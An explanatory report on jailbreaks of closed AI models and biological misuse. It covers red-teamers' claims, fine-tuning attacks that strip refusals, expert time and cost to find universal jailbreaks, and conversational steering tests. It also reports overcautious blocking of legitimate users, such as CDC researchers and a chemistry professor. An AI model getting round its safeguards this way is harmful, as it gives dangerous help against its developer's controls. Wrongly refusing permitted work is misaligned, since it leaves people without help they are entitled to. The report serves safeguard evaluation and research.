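# Jailbreakers' doubts about the safeguards on closed AI models, and what they mean for biological misuse

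## Who doubts that safeguards on closed models hold, and what exactly do they claim?

Safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to keep people from using its model to do harm. Developers can apply the most safeguards to closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, on its own computers, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's app or programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, so a user can train away any protection the developer built in.

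The safeguards on a closed model work at different points. Refusal training, done before release, teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate system that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Monitoring checks an account's conversations, often after the fact, for signs of misuse that the other layers missed. Account controls, mainly bans, determine who can use the model. Adam Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, discussed these layers in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a mid-2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He thought bans were weak for now because banned users can easily get back in. He also described a newer practice of setting very wide margins, so that a classifier blocks even harmless questions close to a dangerous subject.

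Labs rely on these safeguards to prevent biological misuse because the same knowledge can help both a researcher and a would-be poisoner. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic can deploy models past a set threshold of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capability only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a jailbreak undoes those safeguards.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain; FAR.AI sets the threshold at three quarters. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two basic reasons why refusal training can fail. Developers also train the model to be helpful, which can conflict with refusing, and refusal training covers far fewer situations than the model can handle.

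Red-teaming is attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Some people do it professionally and others as a hobby. Several of the best-known red-teamers say publicly that the safeguards on closed models do not hold, though they do not all mean the same thing by this.

### Pliny the Liberator, BT6 and BASI

The most famous doubter is Pliny the Liberator, earlier Pliny the Prompter, who is anonymous and posts jailbreaks on the social network X, often on the day a model comes out. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Pliny posted a working jailbreak about four hours later, VentureBeat (2024) reported. In written answers to the same outlet, Pliny called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors". At the time, Pliny found models hardest to jailbreak if they had tight limits on input or strict filters that wiped the whole conversation.

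By December 2025 the claim had grown broader. Asked in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025) whether any AI had resisted, Pliny answered "Not yet" and said that the break had come on day one every time. Some companies had trained their models on Pliny's published material, which made those models harder to break in a single message, but they still broke with a little more work. Pliny usually counts a model as broken if it gives a recipe for an illegal drug, because that answer is easy to verify. This is a fair test of whether a refusal has given way, but a much weaker test of the layers that labs have built specifically around biological weapons, since a lab may guard one subject far more heavily than another.

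Pliny's deeper objection is that locking down models has very little to do with safety in the world. In *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Pliny allowed that locking down a CBRN benchmark is good engineering and helps a lab with publicity and business customers, but called the effort a waste of time because any seasoned attacker will quickly switch models. The phrase "security theater", often associated with Pliny, came from one of the hosts, who compared guardrails to airport pat-downs.

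Pliny developed that argument in the TWiT interview, saying that even if a lab stopped most jailbreaks, a serious criminal would take an open-weight model and train it further for the job. Pliny added that it might be different if the labs were really far ahead of open models, a condition others tend to omit when they repeat the argument. Pliny thinks real mitigation happens in "meatspace", the physical world. Governments restrict sales of the ingredients for illegal drugs, and Pliny expects similar measures to deal with the new dangers, including biological ones. Pliny also said that, as far as is known, nobody has really used AI to create a bioweapon.

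Two groups have formed around Pliny. BASI is an open community on the chat service Discord, which Pliny started in 2023; estimates of its size in late 2025 ranged from 40,000 to 100,000 members. BT6 is a smaller, vetted collective with 28 members, according to the hosts' notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*. BT6's website, *Frontier AI Red Team*, describes the group as an elite collective and "the last line of offense". John V, who speaks for BT6 alongside Pliny, described many classifiers and guardrails as lacklustre, ineffective and an obstacle to skilled researchers. He and Pliny would rather see work on how models function inside and on the software around them. When BT6 finds a vulnerability, it recommends fixing the surrounding system before retraining the model.

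Jailbreaking has earned Pliny a reputation, which has led to paid work. Pliny has done red-teaming contracts since at least 2024 and sometimes works part-time for the labs, but told Latent Space that getting wealthy was never the goal and that grants and donations are welcome. According to John V, the industry also uses jailbreakers' work, with several security start-ups scraping the BASI server to build their guardrails.

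Pliny also thinks that information should usually be free, that models are becoming an extension of their users' minds, and that a company that decides what a model may say is on a slippery slope. Someone who believes this would object to guardrails even if they worked, and perhaps object more. This objection doesn't make the claim that guardrails fail false, but it is a reason to consider the two separately.

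### The quarrel over Anthropic's challenge

Pliny's position became widely known through a dispute that began in February 2025. Anthropic had invited the public to break a demonstration version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both requests and answers. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the test had eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and that entrants had to beat them with a single jailbreak.

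Pliny later told the story to Latent Space. An adapted old jailbreak got through about four levels. Then a fault in the interface kept accepting the same earlier output, which carried Pliny through the remaining levels to the closing message. Pliny explained this on X and posted a recording. Anthropic replied to Pliny, who was now back at level one, that it had fixed the bug, that its servers had recorded no winner so far, and that people were welcome to keep trying.

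At that point Pliny asked what was in it for the attackers. Anthropic was collecting their work for free, and Pliny wanted it to publish the data so everyone could learn from it. Anthropic instead offered a bounty, which the podcast's hosts put at $30,000 and Pliny recalled as either $20,000 or $30,000. Anthropic kept the data closed, and Pliny, who had said in advance that only open data would do, did not take part. Pliny also complains that the automated judge passed bad answers and failed good ones, and that "one jailbreak" is hard to define when every level has a new question. One of the hosts thought it looked as if Anthropic had added the single-jailbreak rule later, but VentureBeat's launch report already includes it.

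The episode settles little, because Pliny did not beat the classifiers but stopped before anyone could find out whether they would have held. It still fits poorly with the claim "day one every time".

The demand for open data was consistent with the jailbreakers' other work. The year before, Pliny and BASI had helped build LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, a public jailbreaking game whose makers planned to release the data after a short delay for disclosure. BT6 also asks for open data in its contracts, and John V said that companies have withdrawn offers of work because of this.

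### Gray Swan and Haize Labs

Gray Swan is a company with a commercial interest in doubts about safeguards. Two Carnegie Mellon professors, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, founded it out of their research on how to fool machine-learning systems. It runs the Gray Swan Arena, where labs sponsor contests and members of the public win prizes for breaking models. It also trains models that attack other models automatically, and sells businesses a guardrail called Cygnal. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board and serves on its safety and security committee.

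In June 2026 Fredrikson said, in Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, that when frontier labs bring in a new model, Gray Swan can still find ways to make it misbehave. Kolter said that safety, unlike most abilities, has not traditionally improved just because models got bigger, so developers have to train for it explicitly. Wei and colleagues had argued much the same three years earlier. Kolter also expects demand for specialist AI security firms to keep growing. As the founder of such a firm he has a commercial interest in that prediction, but he may well be right.

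Much of Gray Swan's recent work tests whether an outsider can hijack an AI agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf, by planting instructions in something the agent reads. The user is the victim of that attack, whereas in biological misuse the user is the attacker and has to get long, correct, dangerous answers out of the model. Gray Swan's Andy Zou (2025), in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reported that contestants had broken every agent in a contest earlier that year. That result therefore concerns agents that leak passwords or ignore company policy. Zou also warned that fixed test sets give false reassurance because real attackers adapt. Gray Swan, which sells a guardrail, doesn't claim that guardrails are pointless, and Zou said in the same talk that some recent models were making "incredible progress" and that he was generally hopeful.

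Haize Labs, which sells tools that test AI systems automatically, makes a narrower complaint. AI Engineer's *Leonard Tang*, a conference profile of its chief executive, gives his central concern as brittleness, meaning that a small change in wording, context or sound can produce very different behaviour from a system that has passed all its tests. This is a concern about reliability in general, and it bears on biological misuse only because a change of wording might also upset a safeguard. In 2024 the host of The Cognitive Revolution interviewed outside testers of OpenAI's o1, including Tang and two colleagues, for *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2*. In December of that year Haize Labs announced that it had used its red-teaming platform on an AI model for businesses from AI21 Labs. The company has a commercial interest in its claim, because companies that believe ordinary tests miss brittleness have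 a reason to buy its tools.

### FAR.AI

FAR.AI is a nonprofit that tests models for several frontier developers before and after release, works with governments, and publishes findings under its own name, including unflattering ones. Some of the sceptics' evidence comes from its 2025 "Illusory Safety" tests. Its public influence depends on finding weaknesses that others have missed, so it too can gain from bad news, but it also needs the labs to keep working with it. Gleave complained to The Cognitive Revolution that one developer will treat a serious universal jailbreak as an emergency while another replies that fixing it is not on the roadmap.

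Gleave spent a decade working on how to make AI systems withstand attack, and for most of that time he thought the problem was unsolvable. By mid-2026, with FAR.AI's new leaderboard showing wide differences between labs, he had come to think that defenders can win in one area, which is preventing attackers from getting detailed help with harmful requests across a long conversation. An attacker can fool an image classifier just by altering a picture slightly. To get real help from a language model, the attacker needs it to interpret the request correctly and keep giving useful answers for thousands of words without a monitor detecting the misuse. Gleave found that even a jailbroken model's written reasoning tends to reveal the misuse to a monitor. He remains pessimistic about requests that are equally useful for good and bad purposes, and about open-weight models.

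### Four claims that often travel together

Pliny says from experience that every model can be broken, and Fredrikson reported in June 2026 that Gray Swan's attacks still get through. The labs do not deny this. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Taken strictly, the claim is that some jailbreak exists for each model. It does not cover how long the jailbreak takes to find, how many dangerous questions it gets the model to answer, or whether the answers are useful.

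One claim is that attackers have the long-run advantage because they need only one route, while defenders must block them all. This would explain why breaks keep coming. Pliny told Latent Space that defenders are fighting against infinity, because each new model feature adds places to attack, and that attackers keep the advantage as long as this continues. Gleave once believed something close to this but now rejects it for long, detailed help with harmful tasks, so red-teamers openly disagree about the claim.

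Another claim is that blocked users can turn to a different model. This could be true even if some closed model were unbreakable, because it depends on which other models are available. Pliny makes this claim with the condition about the labs' lead. Gleave makes a version of it. He expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards now in use, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's testers Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with success rates of 98 to 100 percent in every domain tested.

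Pliny argues that guardrails mostly burden honest users. In the TWiT interview, he gives the example of a chemistry professor who could no longer use Claude for harmless work because its classifier kept refusing, until Pliny jailbroke it to get the answer. He also believes that each added layer of protection makes a model duller and less capable. Gleave describes a milder case. He asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system classified the question as biology and switched him to a less capable model. He thinks such wide safety margins are workable in biology, though annoying, but not in computer security, where dangerous and ordinary requests look too much alike.

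## What did FAR.AI's "Illusory Safety" tests show in 2025?

Gleave expressed qualified optimism in mid-2026, but his own organisation had published much bleaker results the year before. The best known appeared in February 2025, when *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported that a customer with fine-tuning access could remove nearly all of a closed model's refusals.

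Fine-tuning access lets customers train a closed model further on their own data, usually so that it handles a specialised task or writes in a particular style. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training on its own computers, and the customer then uses the altered model through the API. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, had already pointed out the danger in January 2024, when it called fine-tuning services fundamentally at odds with the guardrails in the original models.

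### The February study

The team tested the strongest model that each of three companies let customers fine-tune at the time: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model, well behind the best that Anthropic sold. The team also tested a smaller version of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. They fine-tuned all four to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted the tunable Claude, screened customers' training data, but the screening did not stop the team. Google did not block harmful training data at all.

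The team measured the results with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that both academics and labs use to test how readily a model helps with harmful requests. It has 60 requests in six categories of harm, such as non-violent crimes, which include fraud, vandalism and cybercrime. A second language model scores each response. A refusal gets zero. If the tested model complied, the second model rates how specific and how convincing the help is, and these ratings give a harmfulness score between 0 and 100 percent. The score reflects both whether the model complied and how good its help appeared, so a score of 80 percent does not mean that the model answered 80 percent of the requests.

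Before the extra training, the models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was Gemini's 6 percent. Afterwards, every model scored above 80 percent and refused very little. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the DeepSeek model answered even the request it refused most often seven times, and the other models behaved similarly. The team found no kind of harm in the benchmark that the models still consistently refused to help with.

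Murphy and colleagues also found that a damaged model could still score high. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93 percent and refused only 1.7 percent of requests, which looked like the most successful attack. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become significantly worse. They reported a different version as their main result, after checking that it typically gave detailed responses.

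The judge also had trouble scoring ordinary jailbreaks, which a user types rather than trains into the model. The team tried about a dozen, and most raised the harmfulness scores, though by much less than fine-tuning did. One automated method sometimes turned a harmful request into a nearly harmless one, and the judge still gave the answer a high score. These flaws cast little doubt on the collapse of refusals, which is easy to see in the answers, but they make the exact scores a poor guide to how much help an attacker would get.

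### The "evil twin" argument

FAR.AI argued from these results that, in general, refusal training changes what a model will do but leaves its knowledge and skills intact. If an attacker can remove the refusals and keep the skills, a developer that offers a tunable model has in effect also released its "evil twin", which is equally capable and will help with anything. By this argument, the original model's refusal rate is a very poor measure of the danger.

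Murphy and colleagues therefore advised developers to test each tunable model both before and after adding safety measures, and to include fine-tuning among the attacks. They said the risk assessment should assume that refusals are an illusion and that the model will help with any request as well as it can. On this view, a model may be safe to release if it knows too little to help with a biological weapon, but refusing requests in tests does not make a more capable model safe.

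The argument depends on the twin being as capable as the original, and the evidence for this is fairly good but indirect. In follow-up work that summer, the team gave four OpenAI models 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, before and after the attack. Three did about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Ordinary jailbreaks often make a model's answers less useful, so fine-tuning gives an attacker an advantage. But MMLU tests general knowledge, which is only a proxy for the ability to do harm.

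The argument is also stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, but a closed model whose safeguards have been removed by fine-tuning still runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can screen its answers, watch the account and shut it down. In early 2025 the companies were making poor use of this advantage. Murphy and colleagues wrote that developers hardly seemed to be trying to defend their fine-tunable models, and that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped the attacks used on the closed ones. They called their own attack relatively primitive and warned that no known defence can guarantee safety against more sophisticated ones.

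The February result is therefore strong evidence that refusal training fails when an attacker can retrain the model. It is much weaker evidence about a closed model's full set of safeguards, because the companies had left out a layer that would have worked.

### Who could use this route, and for what

Someone with only a chatbot app cannot fine-tune the model behind it, and so faces the ordinary safeguards, which are the subject of FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard. Fine-tuning takes a developer account and some technical skill. In the follow-up work, a training job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

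The benchmark is more seriously limited as a test of biological misuse. Its sixty requests cover six kinds of harm, so only a few can be about biological weapons. The judge does not check whether the instructions would work, so a detailed, confident but wrong answer can score well. The study measured willingness to help, not whether harmful answers amount to uplift. Murphy and colleagues described the evidence on real harm as mixed. They thought that models could already cause harm, but not yet harm very different from traditional threats, and they expected that to change fairly soon.

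### The July paper

The full research, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), came out in July 2025 and covered nine closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though the team only partly tested two of them to save money. Their strongest type of attack consistently brought harmfulness scores close to the maximum. Removing the refusals from GPT-4.1, then the newest OpenAI model open to fine-tuning, took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in all. In several cases newer models looked more vulnerable than older ones. The team also tried several strong jailbreaks that need no training, and these stayed below 60 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 50 percent on the other models.

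In its third-quarter newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI later reported scores close to 100 percent for a slightly different list of models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The Gemini 2.5 Flash result comes from the newsletter, as the July paper lists no Google model newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Murphy and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

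When every model scores near the maximum, the benchmark can no longer show which one is more dangerous. Murphy and colleagues acknowledged this in July, writing that if all the attacked models are willing to help, the key question becomes how capable they are, and that StrongREJECT does not assess whether an answer is correct or complete. A better test is hard to build because researchers can't try out harmful plans in the real world, and a public benchmark of extreme harms could serve as instructions. Murphy and colleagues still took the evil-twin argument further than the February study had, calling on developers to make a formal case that a tunable model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

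The paper offered no solution, and later work on defences has made only partial progress. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (October 2025) tested an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs for signs of an attack. The agent could detect some hidden attacks that got past both the screening of training data and the safety tests on the finished model, which is an improvement. But at its best it caught 56.2 percent of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless jobs, so an attacker would still have had a better than two in five chance of getting through.

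### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4

The fine-tuning studies did not cover the models with the labs' strongest protections against biological misuse. Anthropic introduced such protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. In its *AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Safeguards Report* (2025), the company argued that its safeguards met the standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and wrote that it expected new vulnerabilities to emerge.

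FAR.AI found ways around safeguards in 2025, this time without fine-tuning. It also tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before the model's release on August 7. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, GPT-5's safeguards against CBRN misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3, but FAR.AI still bypassed all the real-time safeguards. OpenAI then mitigated the vulnerability before launch. The test did not show that an attacker could have gone on unnoticed, because real-time safeguards do not include later review of conversations or account bans.

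FAR.AI disclosed less about Claude Opus 4. The newsletter described critical vulnerabilities in its safeguards, including those against CBRN misuse, and said FAR.AI had worked with Anthropic to reduce the risk. *STACK* (2025), a research paper on attacking layered safeguards, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed the answers the testers obtained were harmful, and that the companies patched some of the vulnerabilities. This is a weaker claim about fixes than the newsletter made for GPT-5, and FAR.AI was still discussing further improvements with OpenAI that autumn.

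These tests bear more directly on the labs' claims about biological misuse than the fine-tuning studies do, because they targeted leading models with safeguards built to prevent such misuse, and the companies themselves accepted that the answers were harmful. But the newsletter, which also asks for donations, does not give the number of hours the testers needed or the share of dangerous questions the models answered, so it is hard to tell how much harder GPT-5 was to break than o3.

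GPT-5 could still be jailbroken after the problems FAR.AI had found were fixed. SC Media reported that OpenAI and outside testers had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming the model, yet at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day of its release. Those groups said they had obtained instructions for explosive devices, which doesn't show that the protections against biological misuse also failed.

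### Fine-tuning access in late 2026

OpenAI is now closing the fine-tuning route that FAR.AI used. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products due for retirement, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start doing so from May 7, 2026. From July 2, only customers who had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could train another, and from January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. OpenAI gives no reason in the notice, so it would be wrong to treat the closure as a response to FAR.AI.

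The remaining customers cannot fine-tune OpenAI's best models. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote in May 2026 that customers could tune only versions of GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 for retirement in October, which leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025. OpenAI tests customers' tuned models for safety and blocks those that fail, but the check has sometimes been erratic. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a model had failed after training on data that had passed before, and was told that OpenAI had released a fix.

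Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, announced that existing customers could keep fine-tuning the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both of which FAR.AI had stripped of their refusals, and gave others until March 31, 2026 to sign up. At least under the rules it published in early 2025, Microsoft screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set level, then tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

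Google offers customers the most recent models for fine-tuning. Its ordinary Gemini API has had no tunable model since May 2025, as Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* explains, but business customers can still fine-tune through its cloud service. In August 2026, Google's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Access may be narrower than the list suggests, because at least one customer had to ask for permission to tune the 3.1 model (Dev_Team1, *Allowlist request*, Google's forum).

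Google's checks are less clear. The steps for starting a tuning job in Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* do not mention safety screening, though Google could run checks without listing them there. Of the three services FAR.AI tested in 2025, only Google's did not screen training data, so the evil-twin argument probably applies more to Google's tunable models than to OpenAI's ageing ones.

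In July 2025, Claude 3 Haiku was still the strongest Anthropic model that customers could fine-tune, more than a year after its release. It is uncertain whether they can still fine-tune it. Anthropic had not opened Claude Opus 4 to fine-tuning, so an attacker who wanted that model's help had to get past its classifiers.

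## How hard are closed models to jailbreak in 2026?

How hard closed models are to jailbreak depends on what testers measure. The UK AI Security Institute times how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, FAR.AI estimates what finding one would cost, and Gray Swan reports the break rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. No formula converts one of these figures into another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper published with the think tank GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models.

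### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that its red-teamers found a universal jailbreak in every system they attacked. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

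The Institute tested two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, by trying to jailbreak both with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model and more than seven hours to break the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. The Institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including real-time monitoring and faster fixes for jailbreaks that testers report.

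The two times measure different work, however, because the expert found and used a public attack on the earlier model but had to invent a new one for the later model. If someone published that new attack, the next person might again need only minutes, until the developer fixed the hole. The seven hours therefore mostly measure protection against people who have to find their own attack, and the Institute expects a novice to take far longer. The later model also dates from 2025 at the latest, so the seven hours are not a timing for models on sale in late 2026.

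Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, called time "a pretty rough metric". His team's times varied widely by type of harm and by company. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the newest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies thinks this variation is why outsiders find the subject so confusing. A company publishes a document in which its model looks very robust, soon afterwards someone on X posts an offensive answer from it, and the document and the post can both be accurate. Pliny's day-one breaks, usually tested with drug recipes, are likewise compatible with a biological safeguard that takes an expert most of a working day to beat.

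Davies also argued that safeguards have improved because companies invested in them, and that smarter models have contributed little. Many researchers had hoped that more capable models would recognize attempts to misuse them. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models tended to do slightly better, but the trend was far too weak to produce a 40-fold change.

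That comparison is better evidence against capability as the explanation than for protection. The attacks came from a contest about AI agents and covered many kinds of harm, and the Institute did not compare robustness with what each company had spent. The contrast within a single model is more persuasive. A model is equally capable whatever the user asks, so capability can't explain why its biology safeguards took 30 times as long to break as those for other subjects, but extra protection built for biology can.

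How long an expert takes to jailbreak a model also depends on the expert. Davies said that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress, and he thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. If testers get faster, a model could become harder to break without taking them any longer. Measuring time also leaves out how many accounts an attacker would lose along the way.

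### What a search costs

FAR.AI estimated how much a jailbreak costs in dollars, rather than how long it takes an expert. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on four closed models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They accessed all four through their APIs, as an ordinary customer would.

Most jailbreaks combine several tricks. The team assembled 67 tricks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 that seemed likely to work.

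The requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and half were more general but plainly harmful. To limit costs, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. An attack that worked on at least half of them went on to 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, to all 72. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72, or three quarters. An answer counted as a success only if automated judges found that it was compliant, relevant and contained enough of the harmful content requested.

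Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The costs reported in the news, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the jailbreaks found may be near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tries one combination at a time, tests it on eight requests, and runs a full test of about 100 only if it looks promising. This attacker's cost is roughly the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of combinations they must try and the number of attempts spent on each, with an adjustment for near-copies. This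 gives the following estimates.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

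The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on cost for searches that found no working attack. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 such attacks would work, which sets a minimum on how long an attacker would have to keep looking. The true cost could be far higher, or there could be no working attack to find. Every model for which the search found nothing gets the same bound, so it can't be used to rank those models.

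For biological misuse, the most important result is that random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini. The $58 and $278 are therefore not prices for help with a biological weapon. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), stated that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the full results contradict this. The post also put Grok's cost in the cyber domain at $24, against $206 for the modelled attacker, which shows how much the dollar figure depends on the method of calculation. The ranking of the models, however, stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

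Grok's recent history fits Davies's argument about investment. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biological jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none was universal on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier. A general gain in intelligence would be unlikely to have helped only in biology.

The empty biology column calls for some caution, though. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 responses by hand and found that the automated judges had missed 20 of the 60 real biology jailbreaks, the worst rate of any domain. If the judges missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67 percent and fall short of the threshold. The errors cannot be spread that evenly, since the judges detected the ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but they could have hidden some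 for Grok 4.5 or Gemini. The clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI are better supported, because human reviewers confirmed no jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen responses from two of their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because these cost much more to run, though they acknowledged that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would give anyone uplift. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and anyone else would have to build them first. However, a skilled jailbreaker might need far fewer attempts than a random search.

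These omissions matter less for FAR.AI's purpose, which was to set a minimum requirement. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered version of these common attacks should reliably get a model to help in the five domains. Other developers already block such attacks with publicly described methods, such as classifiers and monitoring of a model's reasoning, so a model that fails is behind its competitors. The test is only a minimum bar, as Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution, and a model that passes may still be insecure.

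The two clean results support Gleave's new optimism about defence, but he took the other two as proof that voluntary commitments are not enough and that someone outside the companies has to set the standard. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results did not comprehensively assess Gemini's safety, since not all jailbreaks are equally severe, and that Google protects its models in several layers. Shah has a point about severity, which FAR.AI did not measure, and this kind of test would not show whether Google later detects and bans the attacker. But his reply does not explain why the other companies' models resisted the same attacks, under the same rules, in the domains where Gemini did not.

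### How often an attempt succeeds

Jailbreak success rates come mostly from contests and automated tests, and they depend heavily on what the organisers count as an attempt. In the 2025 contest that Zou described, which targeted AI agents and not biological safeguards, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded.

In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models do on safety tests, had results for 54 models on its biological test. The test includes single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The chance that one attempt would break a model's safeguards was 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3 percent for its GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These models are newer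 than the ones on FAR.AI's July leaderboard.

All three did slightly better on Gray Swan's chemical test, where the rates were 1.4, 2.3 and 5.7 percent. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, by contrast, biology was the only domain in which Grok's and Gemini's safeguards held. The two organisations used different attacks, questions and models, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither set should be taken as a general measure of how well labs guard against biological misuse.

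Much higher figures appeared in July 2026, when the technology company Cisco tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that Cisco's researchers gradually steered each conversation around the model's restrictions within five messages, with success rates of up to 88 percent. Vivek (2026), in *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, used a blunter headline, which describes the chatbots as "coughing up bioweapon recipes".

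Cisco and FAR.AI ran different kinds of tests, which may explain why Cisco's result seems to conflict with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month. Cisco's researchers worked through a conversation step by step, while FAR.AI sent fixed attacks with at most a scripted follow-up. Cisco counted information about biological weapons as a success, a category that can range from textbook facts to dangerous instructions, while FAR.AI required detailed help with most of the requests in a domain. The 88 percent is also the highest rate Cisco found, not a typical one. Cisco's test is good evidence that patient conversation can get round a refusal, but weaker evidence that the chatbots produced the material that labs guard most closely.

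Reported success rates can differ widely just because testers define an attempt differently. In its contests, Gray Swan counts every user message as an attempt. If a five-message conversation ends in a jailbreak, the success rate is 20 percent by that count, but a tester who counted whole conversations would record 100 percent.

None of these tests penalizes a model for wrongly blocking questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all of them. Labs cannot ignore wrongly blocked questions. Constantin also reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

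### From one attempt to many

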